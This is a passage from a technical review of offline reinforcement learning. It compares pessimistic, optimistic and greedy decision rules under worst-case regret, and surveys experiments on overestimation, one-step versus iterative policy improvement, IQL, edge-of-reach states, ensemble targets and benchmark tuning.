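| LCB | 0 | 16 |
| Greedy | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| UCB | 15.6 | Less than 0.1 |

LCB never chooses the rare treatment, even if all four patients who received it survived, while UCB chooses it if at least two of them survived. Both columns have the same number of records, so the hospital can't tell from the size of its dataset which column it is in.

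Rules that are "minimax optimal up to a constant" can also differ greatly in worst-case regret. Suppose one arm has a known value of 0.5 and the other has 100 records, with a standard error of 0.1. The greedy choice has a worst-case regret of about 0.017. Adding two standard errors to the estimate, or subtracting them, raises this about sixfold, to 0.105. The greedy choice is therefore the best of the three by this standard, although they are equivalent under the theorem. The theorem's upper bound on regret is even looser. With 100 arms, it falls below 1, the largest possible regret, only when every arm has more than about 770 records.

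### Where each rule does well

Xiao and colleagues next derived upper bounds on expected regret that depend on the particular problem. The arms are numbered from best to worst, Δᵢ is the difference in true mean between the best arm and arm i, and eᵢ = β/√nᵢ. Each rule's expected regret is at most δ plus the smallest value, over all arms i, of the expression in the table.

| Rule | Expression | When it is small |
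|---|---|---|
| LCB | Δᵢ + 2eᵢ | Some good arm has many records |
| UCB | Δᵢ + 2 × the largest eⱼ among arms worse than i | All arms worse than some good arm have many records |
| Greedy | Δᵢ + eᵢ + the largest eⱼ among arms worse than i | A good arm and all arms worse than it have many records |

A short calculation explains the difference between LCB and UCB. When every average is within its error limit, LCB's regret is at most twice the error limit of the best arm, as earlier proofs showed. UCB gives the best arm a score of at least its true mean μ\*. The chosen arm scores at least as high, but its score is at most its own true mean plus 2e, so

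μ\* ≤ true mean of the chosen arm + 2e(chosen arm)

UCB's regret is therefore at most twice the error limit of the arm it chooses. A bad arm with many records has a small error limit, so UCB will not choose it.

Xiao and colleagues checked these predictions in simulations with 100 arms, whose means fell from 1 in steps of 0.01. LCB did best when 30% of the data came from the best arm and the rest came from the other arms. It also did best when the 30% came from the tenth-best arm, because that arm's mean is only 0.09 lower than the best arm's. UCB did best when only 0.01% of the data came from the best arm, and also when the ten best arms were rarely sampled.

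UCB's condition is harder to meet, which is a possible reason to prefer LCB. Suppose there are ten arms, five of them have unlimited records, and the others have one record each. If the well-sampled arms are the 2nd, 5th, 6th, 9th and 10th best, LCB's limit is the gap between the best arm and the 2nd. UCB's limit is the gap between the best arm and the 8th, because only below the 8th are all the arms well sampled. UCB has the lower limit only if the five well-sampled arms are exactly the five worst. There are 252 ways to choose five arms from ten, so if all are equally likely, LCB has the lower limit with a probability of at least 251/252. With k arms of which m are well sampled, the general formula is

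1 − m!(k − m)!/k!

With two arms, this is only one half.

This result compares upper limits on regret, and a rule with a higher limit can still have lower regret. For a rough check on actual regret, suppose the arms' mean rewards are evenly spaced and UCB effectively picks at random among the five arms with one record. UCB then does better than LCB for 10 of the 252 ways to choose those five arms, or about 4%. LCB keeps most of its advantage, although the margin is smaller than the limits suggest.

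In further simulations, Xiao and colleagues measured regret directly. With two arms and unequal sample counts, LCB was the best rule on half of the problems and UCB on the other half. As the number of arms grew, the share of problems on which LCB was best quickly approached 1, whether half or a quarter of the arms were well sampled.

These percentages assume that each set of well-sampled arms is equally likely. If doctors usually chose good treatments, LCB's advantage would be larger. If they had avoided a new treatment that is better than all the old ones, UCB would have the advantage. Comparing rules by the number of problems on which each does better therefore requires a judgement about which problems are likely, which worst-case analysis is meant to avoid.

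### Why no rule is best everywhere

A rule could still be preferable if its regret on every problem were close to that of the best rule for that problem. This comparison has to exclude trivial rules, such as one that always picks arm 1 and so has zero regret whenever arm 1 is best. Xiao and colleagues therefore compared each rule only with rules that are minimax optimal up to a constant. They proved that even then, no rule stays within a constant factor of the best regret on every problem.

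The proof uses two arms and two mirror-image problems. For example, each arm might have 32 records, with true means of 0 and 1 and normal noise with variance 1. The greedy rule picks the arm with the higher average. A rule that leans toward arm 1 picks it unless arm 2's average is higher by more than 1/√32, or about 0.18.

| Rule | Regret if arm 1 is better | Regret if arm 2 is better |
|---|---|---|
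| Greedy | 0.00003 | 0.00003 |
| Leaning toward arm 1 | 0.0000013 | 0.0005 |
| Leaning toward arm 2 | 0.0005 | 0.0000013 |

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about the most powerful statistical tests, implies that no rule can have a regret below 0.00003 on both problems. Every rule therefore has at least 25 times the regret of one of the leaning rules on one of the problems. This factor grows without limit as the number of records increases.

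Xiao and colleagues conclude that any rule that performs optimally in one environment can, in another, suffer "arbitrarily larger regret" than the best rule there. "Larger" refers to a ratio, and in the example all the regrets are tiny and shrink toward zero as the dataset grows. A hospital would have little reason to care about the difference between 0.00003 and 0.0000013. The theorem rules out one definition of the best rule, but it does not show that every rule fails seriously when data are plentiful.

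The result differs from the theory of online bandits, where an algorithm earns rewards while it learns and must keep testing arms that look poor. Some online algorithms are asymptotically optimal on every problem when compared only with algorithms that adapt sufficiently. With a fixed dataset, a rule can favor one arm without having to test the other.

### A standard that favours pessimism

Xiao and colleagues then proposed a criterion that does single out LCB. It divides a rule's regret on each problem by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value. They define this difficulty as the smallest average error that a near-minimax estimator can achieve on that problem when the best arm is known and only its mean has to be estimated. They prove that this error is between two constant multiples of 1/√n\*, where n\* is the number of records of the best arm.

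For LCB, the ratio of regret to difficulty is never more than

c √(log N)

where N is the total number of records and c may depend on the number of arms. For the greedy choice and UCB, no limit of this kind exists. Suppose the best arm is better than the only other arm by 0.1, and the other arm has a single record with noise of variance 1. However many records the best arm has, the greedy choice has a regret of at least 0.046 and UCB of at least 0.05. The difficulty meanwhile falls toward zero. With 10,000 records of the best arm, 1/√n\* is 0.01, so the greedy choice's regret is about 4.6 times that amount, and with a million records it is 46 times.

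Dividing regret by the difficulty gives less weight to large regret when the best arm has few records, which is when LCB does badly. In the hospital table, LCB lost 16 points when the rare treatment saved 95% of patients. Under the weighted criterion, this loss counts for little because nobody could have estimated that treatment's value well from four patients. Wrongly choosing a rare treatment over a better, well-tested one counts for much more.

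A different weight would favour UCB over LCB. If regret were divided by the largest error limit among the worse arms, UCB's ratio would stay bounded, since its regret is at most about twice that limit, but LCB's ratio would not. For example, if the best arm had one record and a slightly worse arm had a million, LCB would usually choose the worse arm, and the error limit in the denominator would be close to zero. Xiao and colleagues present their criterion as a characterization of pessimism, which is fair because it identifies the problems on which LCB is reliable, but giving those problems the most weight still needs a separate justification.

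Jin and colleagues' lower bound also divides regret by the uncertainty along the best policy's path, so their optimality result and the result for fixed counts use different measures of success.

### Fixed counts and coverage of the best arm

Rashidinejad and colleagues restricted the set of problems rather than adjusting the regret. They assume that the best arm makes up at least a share 1/C\* of the expected data, whereas Xiao and colleagues hold the counts fixed and allow any arm to be best, including the one with the fewest records.

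In Buckman and colleagues' example of 1,000 arms, the arm with 10,000 pulls was good and the 999 arms with one pull each were poor, so LCB succeeded and the greedy choice failed. The result reverses if the pull counts stay the same but the first arm pays 10% of the time and the others 99%. The first arm's lower bound is then about 0.10 − 0.023, or 0.077, and each of the others has a lower bound of at most 1 − 1 = 0. LCB therefore picks the first arm and loses 0.89 in expected reward, while the greedy choice picks one of the others and loses nothing.

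With fixed counts, both versions belong to the same set of problems, so both rules have a poor worst case. In the original version, the best arm supplies 10,000 of the 10,999 records, so C\* is 1.1. In the reversed version, each of the best arms supplies one record, so C\* is 10,999. A theorem that assumes C\* is at most 2, for example, covers only the original version, which is why LCB can do better under that assumption.

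Coverage of the best policy has become the usual standard in teaching and surveys. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces pessimism with LCB for bandits under this assumption. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls offline optimism "counterproductive" because it produces policies that confidently choose poorly supported actions. That description fits when those actions are bad, but in Xiao and colleagues' simulations where good arms were rarely sampled, the same tendency made UCB the best rule.

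Others have drawn more limited conclusions. *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback* (2022) concludes from the fixed-count results that pessimism "may not necessarily play a special role" in offline optimization, but argues that it remains effective for guarantees that depend on the comparison policy. Jiang and Xie similarly note that LCB can compete with any good arm that has plenty of data, even if the best arm has little. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that existing problem-specific analyses mostly assume data that include good actions. It is still an open question whether some optimism could improve the results when the behaviour policy rarely takes good actions.

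Xiao and colleagues' analysis assumes that every arm has at least one record, so it excludes wholly unsupported actions, which motivated many pessimistic methods. If an arm had nᵢ = 0, its average would not exist and α/√nᵢ would be infinite. LCB would never choose that arm, UCB always would, and the greedy choice would be undefined.

A greedy rule needs a default value for untried arms, and that default can determine which arm it chooses. Rashidinejad and colleagues set the estimate to 0 when an arm has no records. Rewards in their setting lie between 0 and 1, so their greedy rule is already pessimistic about untried arms. A default of 1 would make it optimistic about them. Their finding that the greedy choice is minimax optimal therefore concerns sampling error, and it gives no reason to trust a neural network's estimate for an action that never appears in the dataset.

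### Pessimism as a preference

Decision theory offers a defence of pessimism that does not depend on regret. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved in 1989 that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms ranks options by *maxmin expected utility*. Such a person considers a set of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest expected utility under any of them.

One of the axioms, *uncertainty aversion*, requires that someone who is indifferent between two uncertain options like a random mixture of them at least as much as either one. Suppose a person knows nothing about a treatment and is indifferent between a bet that it works and a bet that it fails. If a coin toss decides which bet to take, the chance of winning is one half whether or not the treatment works, and the axiom allows the person to prefer the coin toss to either bet. Another axiom, *certainty independence*,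 requires that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers.

LCB is a maxmin rule if the set of distributions contains every combination of arm values within the confidence limits, because each arm's lowest expected reward is then its lower confidence bound. Xiao and colleagues accept this as a reason for pessimism if the user's preferences follow the axioms, but they wanted a justification based on regret.

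The axioms also do not determine the size of the penalty. They imply that some set of distributions represents the person's preferences, but that set need not match a 95% confidence interval or any other interval calculated from the data. It may even contain a single distribution, in which case the person satisfies every axiom while maximizing ordinary expected utility, with no penalty for uncertainty. The theorem can justify a pessimistic rule for someone who dislikes uncertainty, but it does not establish whether or how much a person ought to dislike it.

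### Worst-case return and worst-case regret

Buckman and colleagues defined pessimism as finding the policy with the highest worst-case expected return, but they judged their algorithms by worst-case regret. These goals are the same when only one model of the environment is possible, because the best policy's value is then fixed.

They come apart when several models fit the data. Let V(π, M) be the value of policy π in model M, and let V\*(M) be the value of the best policy for that model. The two goals are

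maximize over π: the smallest V(π, M) over all plausible M

minimize over π: the largest V\*(M) − V(π, M) over all plausible M

V\*(M) changes from one model to another, so it no longer subtracts the same amount everywhere.

Jiang and Xie illustrate the difference with two arms. Suppose, for example, that the value of arm 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and that of arm 2 between 0.2 and 0.8. Arm 1 has the better worst-case return, 0.4 against 0.2. Both have a worst-case regret of 0.4, since arm 1 could return 0.4 when arm 2 was worth 0.8, and arm 2 could return 0.2 when arm 1 was worth 0.6. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss halves the worst-case regret to 0.2, because it leads to the worse arm only half the time, but it gives a worst-case return of 0.3, lower than arm 1's. Maximizing worst-case return therefore means choosing arm 1, while minimizing worst-case regret means mixing the two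 arms evenly.

If arm 2's range moves up to between 0.3 and 0.9, the goals lead to different choices of arm even without randomizing. Arm 1 still has the better worst-case return, but its worst-case regret is now 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, compared with 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 for arm 2. With two arms whose values can vary independently, the arm whose range has the higher midpoint always has the lower worst-case regret. If the ranges are symmetric around the estimates, that arm is the greedy choice. This helps explain why LCB has no special advantage under worst-case regret.

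*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses this distinction to criticize the fixed-count result. Xiao and colleagues compared rules that are pessimistic or optimistic about return, but the theorem is about regret. Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that analysing a rule under a measure it was not designed for can lead to unusual conclusions. They regard the two goals as incomparable, because each is optimal by definition under its own measure. The difference is hidden in online learning, because exploration can eventually show which model is true.

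The criticism is sound, but it applies equally to the main proofs in favour of pessimism, because Buckman, Jin, Rashidinejad and their colleagues all state their guarantees in terms of regret. If regret is the wrong measure for LCB, those proofs are also weaker arguments for using it. Judging LCB by worst-case return instead would remove the need for a theorem about regret, but its users would then need a reason to care about the worst return rather than the average one.

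Bhardwaj and colleagues add a further option, called *relative pessimism*. It maximizes the worst-case improvement over a chosen reference policy:

maximize over π: the smallest V(π, M) − V(reference, M) over all plausible M

Keeping the reference policy gives zero improvement in every model, so the learned policy is never worse than the reference as long as the true model is among the plausible ones.

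The choice of reference determines which policy is kept when the data can't show that another is better. In the hospital example, all four patients given the rare treatment survived, so its plausible survival rate is 50% to 100%, while the usual treatment's is 78% to 80%. If the usual treatment is the reference, switching could lose 30 percentage points, so the hospital keeps the usual treatment. With the same data and ranges but the rare treatment as the reference, switching could lose 22 points, so the hospital keeps the rare treatment.

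Relative pessimism can even lead an agent to take actions that never appear in the dataset. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a row of five cells in which an agent starts in the middle. The leftmost cell gives a reward of 0.1 and the rightmost gives 1, but the dataset contains only moves to the left. An agent trained with ordinary pessimism goes left. If the reference policy goes right, it earns a high reward in some plausible models, where an agent that went left would do much worse. An agent trained with relative pessimism therefore follows the reference to the right. On 14 D4RL datasets, with a near-expert reference trained on other data, the method was no worse than its reference on every dataset and clearly better on five.

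Relative pessimism cannot rank the other goals. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that no policy has a positive worst-case improvement over a reference that already maximizes worst-case return, minimizes worst-case regret, or is the best policy for any single plausible model, including the most optimistic one. Every alternative does no better than the reference in at least one model that fits the data, so the choice between these policies depends on what the user wants to guarantee.

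## Experiments that separate the two causes, 2020 to 2026

The proofs for pessimism cover sampling error and extrapolation error together, so they cannot show which one ruins policies in practice, but an experiment that removes one and leaves the other in place can. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues made the most direct attempt at this in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021).

### One step of improvement or many

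Most offline algorithms alternate between two operations. *Policy evaluation* estimates the Q-values of the current policy from the dataset. *Policy improvement* then shifts the policy toward actions with high estimates, usually with a constraint that keeps it near the behaviour policy. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared three ways of combining them:

- *One-step.* Evaluate the behaviour policy, improve on it once, and stop.
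- *Multi-step.* Evaluate the improved policy, improve it again, and repeat, completing each operation before starting the next.
- *Iterative.* Make one small adjustment to the Q-values, then one to the policy, and repeat many times. BCQ, CQL and most other deep methods work this way.

The one-step method evaluates only the behaviour policy, so its backups use only recorded actions. Its policy improvement step still favours overestimated actions, but no later backup carries those overestimates to other states.

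In the earlier example of a two-stage illness, the usual late-stage treatment saves 79% of patients, and a rare one appears to save everyone because all four patients who received it survived. The one-step method estimates that waiting saves about 79%, because four survivors hardly change an average over thousands of patients. It therefore treats patients immediately, which saves 90%. Without a constraint, it would still choose the rare treatment in the late stage, but its patients never reach that stage.

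Stopping after one step can also miss real improvements. Suppose the other late-stage treatment really saves 95% of patients, and doctors give it to 20% of them, with plenty of records. Under the doctors' policy, waiting saves 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 79 = 82.2%, so the one-step policy is still to treat at once, which saves 90%. A further round of evaluation would show that waiting and then giving the better treatment saves 95%.

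### How errors build up

Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons why repeated policy improvement can fail. One is distribution shift, which leaves fewer relevant records and so makes a policy's estimated value more variable. The other, which they call *iterative error exploitation*, begins when policy improvement favours actions whose values are overestimated. The next evaluation uses the same data and usually starts from the previous Q-values, so it repeats the same errors, and the policy moves further toward the overestimated actions.

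A simplified model shows the mechanism. Let ε(s, a) be the error in the backup for a state-action pair, and assume that it is the same whichever policy the algorithm evaluates. Then

estimated Q(s, a) = true Q(s, a) + expected sum of γᵗ ε(sₜ, aₜ) along the policy's path

The errors act like an extra reward, and the policy collects more of it with each round of improvement. If a policy stays on state-action pairs where the error ε is 0.05, its estimated value is too high by 0.05/(1 − γ), which is 1 when γ is 0.95. The behaviour policy mostly visits well-covered pairs with small errors, so a single improvement step has little error to exploit.

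Iterative error exploitation is therefore selection bias that compounds. Brandfonbrener and colleagues distinguish it from the overestimation that double Q-learning addresses, because without fresh data a program can exploit its errors more and more.

### Retraining on independent data

To tell the two problems apart, Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran the iterative method on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with data from a partly trained policy. They saved policies at various points during training and, for each one, trained a new Q-function from scratch on separate data from the same behaviour policy. They then compared the original and new Q-functions with the returns that the saved policies earned from 1,000 recorded state-action pairs.

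The original Q-functions overestimated these returns. The new ones did not have the same upward bias, but their squared error still tended to grow as the policy moved away from the behaviour policy. Estimates can be unbiased and still be too inaccurate to use. For example, errors of +10 and −10 average zero, but each adds 100 to the total squared error.

This test uses data splitting to diagnose the source of the upward bias. Both datasets have similar gaps because one policy collected both. If networks generally extrapolated upward into those gaps, the new Q-functions would also have been too high. They were not, so the bias must have come largely from selection, meaning that each policy was optimized against one particular set of errors. The growing squared error is due to distribution shift.

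The separation isn't perfect. The new Q-functions were trained from scratch on fresh data, so the test does not show how much of the bias came from reusing the data and how much from reusing the network. The researchers also did not train new policies on the unbiased estimates, and those policies might have been no better if the estimates' squared error was large enough.

In the learning curves, the iterative method often improved at first and then collapsed when the penalty for leaving the behaviour policy was weak. With a strong penalty, all three methods performed about equally because none moved far from that policy. The one-step method usually needed a smaller penalty than the others to perform at its best. The right amount of pessimism for the same dataset therefore depends on how often an algorithm optimizes against its own estimates.

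### When more steps help

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also built a small gridworld that requires no extrapolation. One state always gives a reward of 1, and many others give random rewards with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The dataset has 100 trajectories of 100 steps each, from a policy that is 20% optimal and 80% random. All the errors come from noise in the recorded rewards.

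In the illustrated run, the policy was best after one step. Later steps spread the overestimates from bad states whose sampled rewards happened to be high. Such states are common when data are scarce. The average of four rewards from a bad state is above zero 16% of the time, so about eight out of 50 bad states would look worth visiting. With 16 rewards each, the chance falls to about 2%.

A different behaviour policy reversed the result, and repeated improvement did much better than a single step. This policy visited the noisy states more often, which reduced the errors, and its own values carried less information about the route to the good state.

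The same reversal appears in the D4RL robot datasets. Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran all three methods with the same kind of penalty. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy.

| Dataset | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
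| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

Random data cover more actions, so evaluation is more reliable. A random policy's Q-values are also a poor guide to good behaviour, so there is more to gain from further steps. The datasets differ in both respects, so the reversal cannot be attributed to coverage alone. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed the random and medium HalfCheetah data, the one-step method performed better once the mix included surprisingly few medium trajectories.

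The multi-step score on medium HalfCheetah data has a standard error of 8.6, so its deficit of about 15 points could partly be due to chance. The 30-point deficit on Hopper is much too large to be due to chance.

### Repeated improvement on recorded actions

Repeated improvement does not have to involve unsupported actions. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL) in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*. It never evaluates an unrecorded action during training, but it can still combine good parts of different trajectories. It alternates between two estimates:

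V(s) ← the τ-expectile of Q(s, a) over the recorded actions in s

Q(s, a) ← the average of r + γ V(s′) over the recorded outcomes of a in s

An *expectile* is an average that gives more weight to high values. It is the number m that minimizes the squared distance to the data when values above m have weight τ and values below it have weight 1 − τ. It equals the mean at τ = 0.5 and approaches the maximum as τ approaches 1. To get a policy, IQL imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimates.

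In the example where doctors give the 95% treatment to 20% of patients, the value of waiting is 82.2% at τ = 0.5, 84.9% at 0.7 and 90.1% at 0.9. Only the last exceeds the 90% value of treating at once. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.9 for mazes and 0.7 for robot locomotion.

IQL needs two estimates because taking an expectile directly over outcomes would reward luck. If a treatment saves 60% of patients, and survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the 0.9-expectile of its outcomes is 0.93, even with unlimited records. An algorithm that used this figure would prefer the treatment to a guaranteed value of 0.9. Kostrikov and colleagues avoid this by averaging over outcomes first and applying the expectile only across actions. Methods that skip the averaging can still reward luck. *Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) warns that a network can become risk-seeking, and *Endpoint Replay*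 (2026) describes its own version as unsuitable for highly random environments.

However, averaging does not remove luck from a small sample. All four patients on the rare treatment survived, so their average is still 100%. If the late stage has 100 other records, with 79% survival, IQL at τ = 0.9 gives the stage a value of 84.6%. With 10,000 other records, the value is 79.1%. As in CQL, the protection comes from the treatment's small share of the data, not from the small number of patients who received it.

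Choosing τ is therefore partly a choice about how much selection bias to accept. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ as the degree of optimism within the data, and 0.7 as a balance between the best recorded actions and sampling noise. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), setting τ too high lowered IQL's total score by 16%. Selection bias could explain this drop, but Kostrikov and colleagues note that a high τ also makes optimization harder.

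In the original results, repeated improvement made little difference on nine datasets of running and hopping robots, where IQL scored a total of 692 and the one-step method 685. It mattered much more on six datasets in which a simulated ant must find its way through a maze, where the totals were 378 and 125. Few of the recorded trajectories in the larger mazes go from start to goal, so an algorithm has to join pieces of several. Repeated improvement is evidently not harmful in itself when it stays with recorded actions. IQL still has some pessimism, because it trains two Q-functions and uses the lower estimate.

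Kostrikov and colleagues also found that some of the published scores Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared against, including those for CQL, came from an older version of the datasets, on which scores are generally lower. With matching versions, CQL's total on the nine robot datasets was 699, slightly above the one-step method's. The table above does not have this problem, because Brandfonbrener and colleagues ran all three methods themselves.

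### Large, varied data without a penalty

If data are plentiful and varied, both causes of overestimation should weaken and pessimism should matter less. Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2019) tested this in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded the full training history of DQN, a standard Q-learning agent, on 60 Atari games, with five agents per game and about 50 million steps from each. They trained several algorithms on these records without a penalty or constraint.

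On a scale where random play scores 0% and the fully trained DQN agent scores 100%, the original DQN algorithm reached a median of 83% offline. A version with a different optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, reached 112%. The best method, which trains on random mixtures of many Q-estimates, reached 124% and beat the fully trained agent on 49 games. In preliminary tests on five games, a pessimistic variant that used the lowest estimate instead did substantially worse. The optimizer's effect shows that offline failures can have causes other than selection bias and distribution shift.

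Agarwal and colleagues then varied the amount of data by keeping a random share of the trajectories. On five games, the two best methods still roughly matched the fully trained agent with 10% of the data, but their performance collapsed with 1%. A count-based penalty would have been about ten times larger on the 1% sample than on the full dataset, while a ratio penalty like CQL's would have stayed the same. Smaller samples also leave more state-action pairs with no records, so sampling noise may not fully explain the collapse.

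The variety of the data seems to have mattered more than the skill of the agents that generated it. On most games, training on only the first 20 million frames, when the agents still played poorly, also produced policies better than any in the data. But when Fujimoto and colleagues used Atari data from a single policy, the ordinary algorithms did worse than that policy. These results are consistent if a mixture of policies leaves fewer actions unsupported.

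Agarwal and colleagues tested these agents in the games during training and reported their best performance, because the agents could get worse if training continued. The results therefore relied on live testing, which a hospital could not use to decide when to stop training.

### Failure with a perfect model

Model-based methods such as MOPO add a penalty where their model of the environment is uncertain. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changed nothing else. The penalty fell to zero, and scores dropped by more than 80% on five of nine datasets. This suggests that model errors are not the only reason these methods need a penalty.

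The table compares MOBILE, then the leading method of this type, with RAVL, the alternative that Sims and colleagues propose.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

With the true dynamics, every method whose only pessimism is a model-uncertainty penalty becomes the same algorithm, so the MOBILE result applies to all of them.

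The failures come from the length of the simulated runs. To stop model errors from accumulating, these methods start each run from a recorded state and end it after a few steps, k. Some states can be reached from the recorded states in k steps but no fewer. Sims and colleagues call these *edge-of-reach* states. The run ends when the agent arrives at one, so it never tries an action there. Backups use the values of these states as targets but never update them, and the policy heads for whichever ones happen to have high estimates.

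Sims and colleagues checked this explanation on a Walker2d dataset, where the Q-values grew so large that rewards of about 100 million would have been needed to justify them, while the sampled rewards stayed below 10. They also built a simple task in which a point moves around a plane for 30 steps, and trained a policy on runs of 10 steps. The policy improved at first, then began to move toward unfamiliar states, and finally moved without regard to the reward. Supplying the correct values only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states in training, fixed the problem.

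This is strong evidence that missing data can start the failure. An exact simulator provides unlimited, accurate experience of every state and action that the short runs cover, so the overestimates began where the agent had no experience, not with sampling noise. Maximization then made them worse. Fujimoto and colleagues could not establish this with their two-agent test.

RAVL applies pessimism to the value estimates instead of the model. It trains several Q-functions from different starting points and uses the lowest estimate in each backup. The Q-functions disagree most at edge-of-reach states, so taking the minimum lowers the estimates most there, where the correction is needed. Sims and colleagues argue that older penalties on model uncertainty worked largely by accident, because models also tend to be uncertain far from the data, where edge-of-reach states are likely to be. MOPO's guarantee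 holds for full-length simulations, but the practical algorithm cuts them short. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that models for these benchmarks are very accurate, and that model errors could matter more elsewhere.

### Pessimistic targets that raise estimates

Results for a pessimistic algorithm are evidence about pessimism only if the algorithm actually lowers its estimates. Many methods train a group of Q-functions and give them all the same target, such as the group's mean minus its standard deviation. Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) proved in *Why So Pessimistic?* that these shared targets can raise some estimates.

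A penalty on one state-action pair may raise a network's estimate for another, because fitted functions generalize. If a straight line is fitted to several points, lowering the points at one end can raise the line beyond the other end. A network can respond similarly.

For example, suppose the standard deviations for pairs A and B are 1 and 2, and that lowering the target for B by one unit raises the estimate for A by 0.8. With shared targets, the total penalty on A is 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6, which is a bonus. The other method trains each Q-function on its own targets and calculates the standard deviation only at the end. The penalty on A is then a standard deviation, so it cannot be negative, and if the errors are independent it is √(1² + 1.6²), or about 1.9.

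The proof applies to extremely wide networks and to linear models. Ghasemipour and colleagues ran 1,000 random linear problems, discarded those in which the calculation could diverge, and found a bonus for at least one pair in 221 of them.

A method with independent targets scored 73 and 71 in the two large ant mazes, against 40 and 48 for IQL. Versions of it with shared targets differed by only two lines of code and failed in every maze. But on the simpler robot tasks, four Q-functions that shared the lowest estimate as their target did as well as independent ones. RAVL, which also shares the lowest estimate, works well on such tasks too.

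Independent targets did not remove the need for other forms of pessimism. When a dataset contained only expert behaviour, Ghasemipour and colleagues had to add a penalty similar to CQL's. They suggest that a group of networks cannot accurately estimate the value of bad actions if the data contain no examples of them. In one of the large mazes, where the recorded behaviour was more varied, the best setting for this penalty was zero.

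### Good policies from wrong rewards

A pessimistic method can also succeed for reasons unrelated to accurate values. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments on about 16,000 agents trained with five algorithms. Some agents were trained with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards in place of the true rewards. On several datasets these agents still learned good policies, and some beat agents trained on the true rewards.

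The explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. A Hopper recording ends when the robot falls, so long recordings generally show better behaviour. A pessimistic algorithm avoids leaving the data, and staying within it for a long time requires staying upright. If every reward is zero, all recorded behaviour looks equally good, and the penalty alone determines what the agent learns.

Pessimistic value iteration shows the same effect in a small gridworld where the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings stop early if the agent touches the lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. Pessimistic value iteration learned to reach the key under all three kinds of wrong reward, although imitating the data failed.

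The effect largely disappeared on HalfCheetah, where every recording lasts 1,000 steps. Agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better there than the behaviour policy or plain imitation, except with expert data. They also did worse than agents trained on true rewards when the Hopper and Walker2d data came from many different policies, which offer many ways to stay within the data. This bias therefore probably has little effect on the comparison between one-step and repeated improvement on HalfCheetah, but it may explain part of the large gap on medium Hopper data.

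With zero rewards there are no lucky rewards to select, so good performance is evidence that pessimism kept the agent in familiar states rather than that it corrected overestimates. The researchers recommend training on wrong rewards as a control. They measure the data's helpful bias by dividing the best possible score by the difference between that score and the worst score of any agent trained on wrong rewards. If the best possible score is 100, the measure is 100/20 = 5 when the worst agent scores 80, and 100/100 = 1 when it scores 0.

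### Tuning and selection in the benchmarks

More recent work has overturned many older rankings. Offline algorithms have settings, such as the size of the penalty, and researchers have often tried many values in the real environment before reporting a score. In *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) took the number of these trials into account when comparing algorithms. For each of ten algorithms on nine datasets, they trained 20 policies with randomly chosen settings. They then simulated a user who has eight of these policies and looks for the best by running them one episode at a time.

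No algorithm did well on every dataset. The strongest were IQL and ReBRAC, which penalizes departures from the recorded actions. On tasks other than running and hopping, MOPO, MOReL and a third model-based method never ranked above sixth and did not beat plain imitation. Jackson and colleagues left CQL out of their combined implementation because its performance did not justify its complexity.

Tuning can substantially change a single algorithm's score. *Guided Flow Policy* (2025) reports that ReBRAC's score on a set of large ant mazes rose from 81 to 95.9 with better settings. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) finds that both tuning and the choice of datasets can change which algorithm performs best, even when as many datasets are chosen as in an established benchmark.

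Brandfonbrener and colleagues also tuned each method by testing six penalty sizes in the environment. This tuning probably helped the multi-step and iterative methods most, since a poor penalty hurt them more. Someone who cannot test policies before use might therefore gain more from the one-step method than you would expect from its scores.

Choosing among policies by their test scores can also introduce selection bias. On a Hopper dataset, Jackson and colleagues found that a simulated user sometimes chose a worse policy after running more trial episodes. The cause was a group of policies that were mediocre on average but occasionally scored higher than the best policies ever did. When the user has run each policy only once, trying another policy adds another chance that the highest score is a lucky one. This is the optimizer's curse without distribution shift, because every score comes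 from running the policy in the real environment.

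## Bayesian alternatives to pessimism, 2022 to 2026

A pessimistic method prepares for the worst environment that fits the data, or something close to it. A Bayesian method instead gives every possible environment a probability and looks for the policy with the best average result. It starts from a prior belief P(M) about which environment M is the true one, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(M | data) ∝ P(M) × P(data | M)

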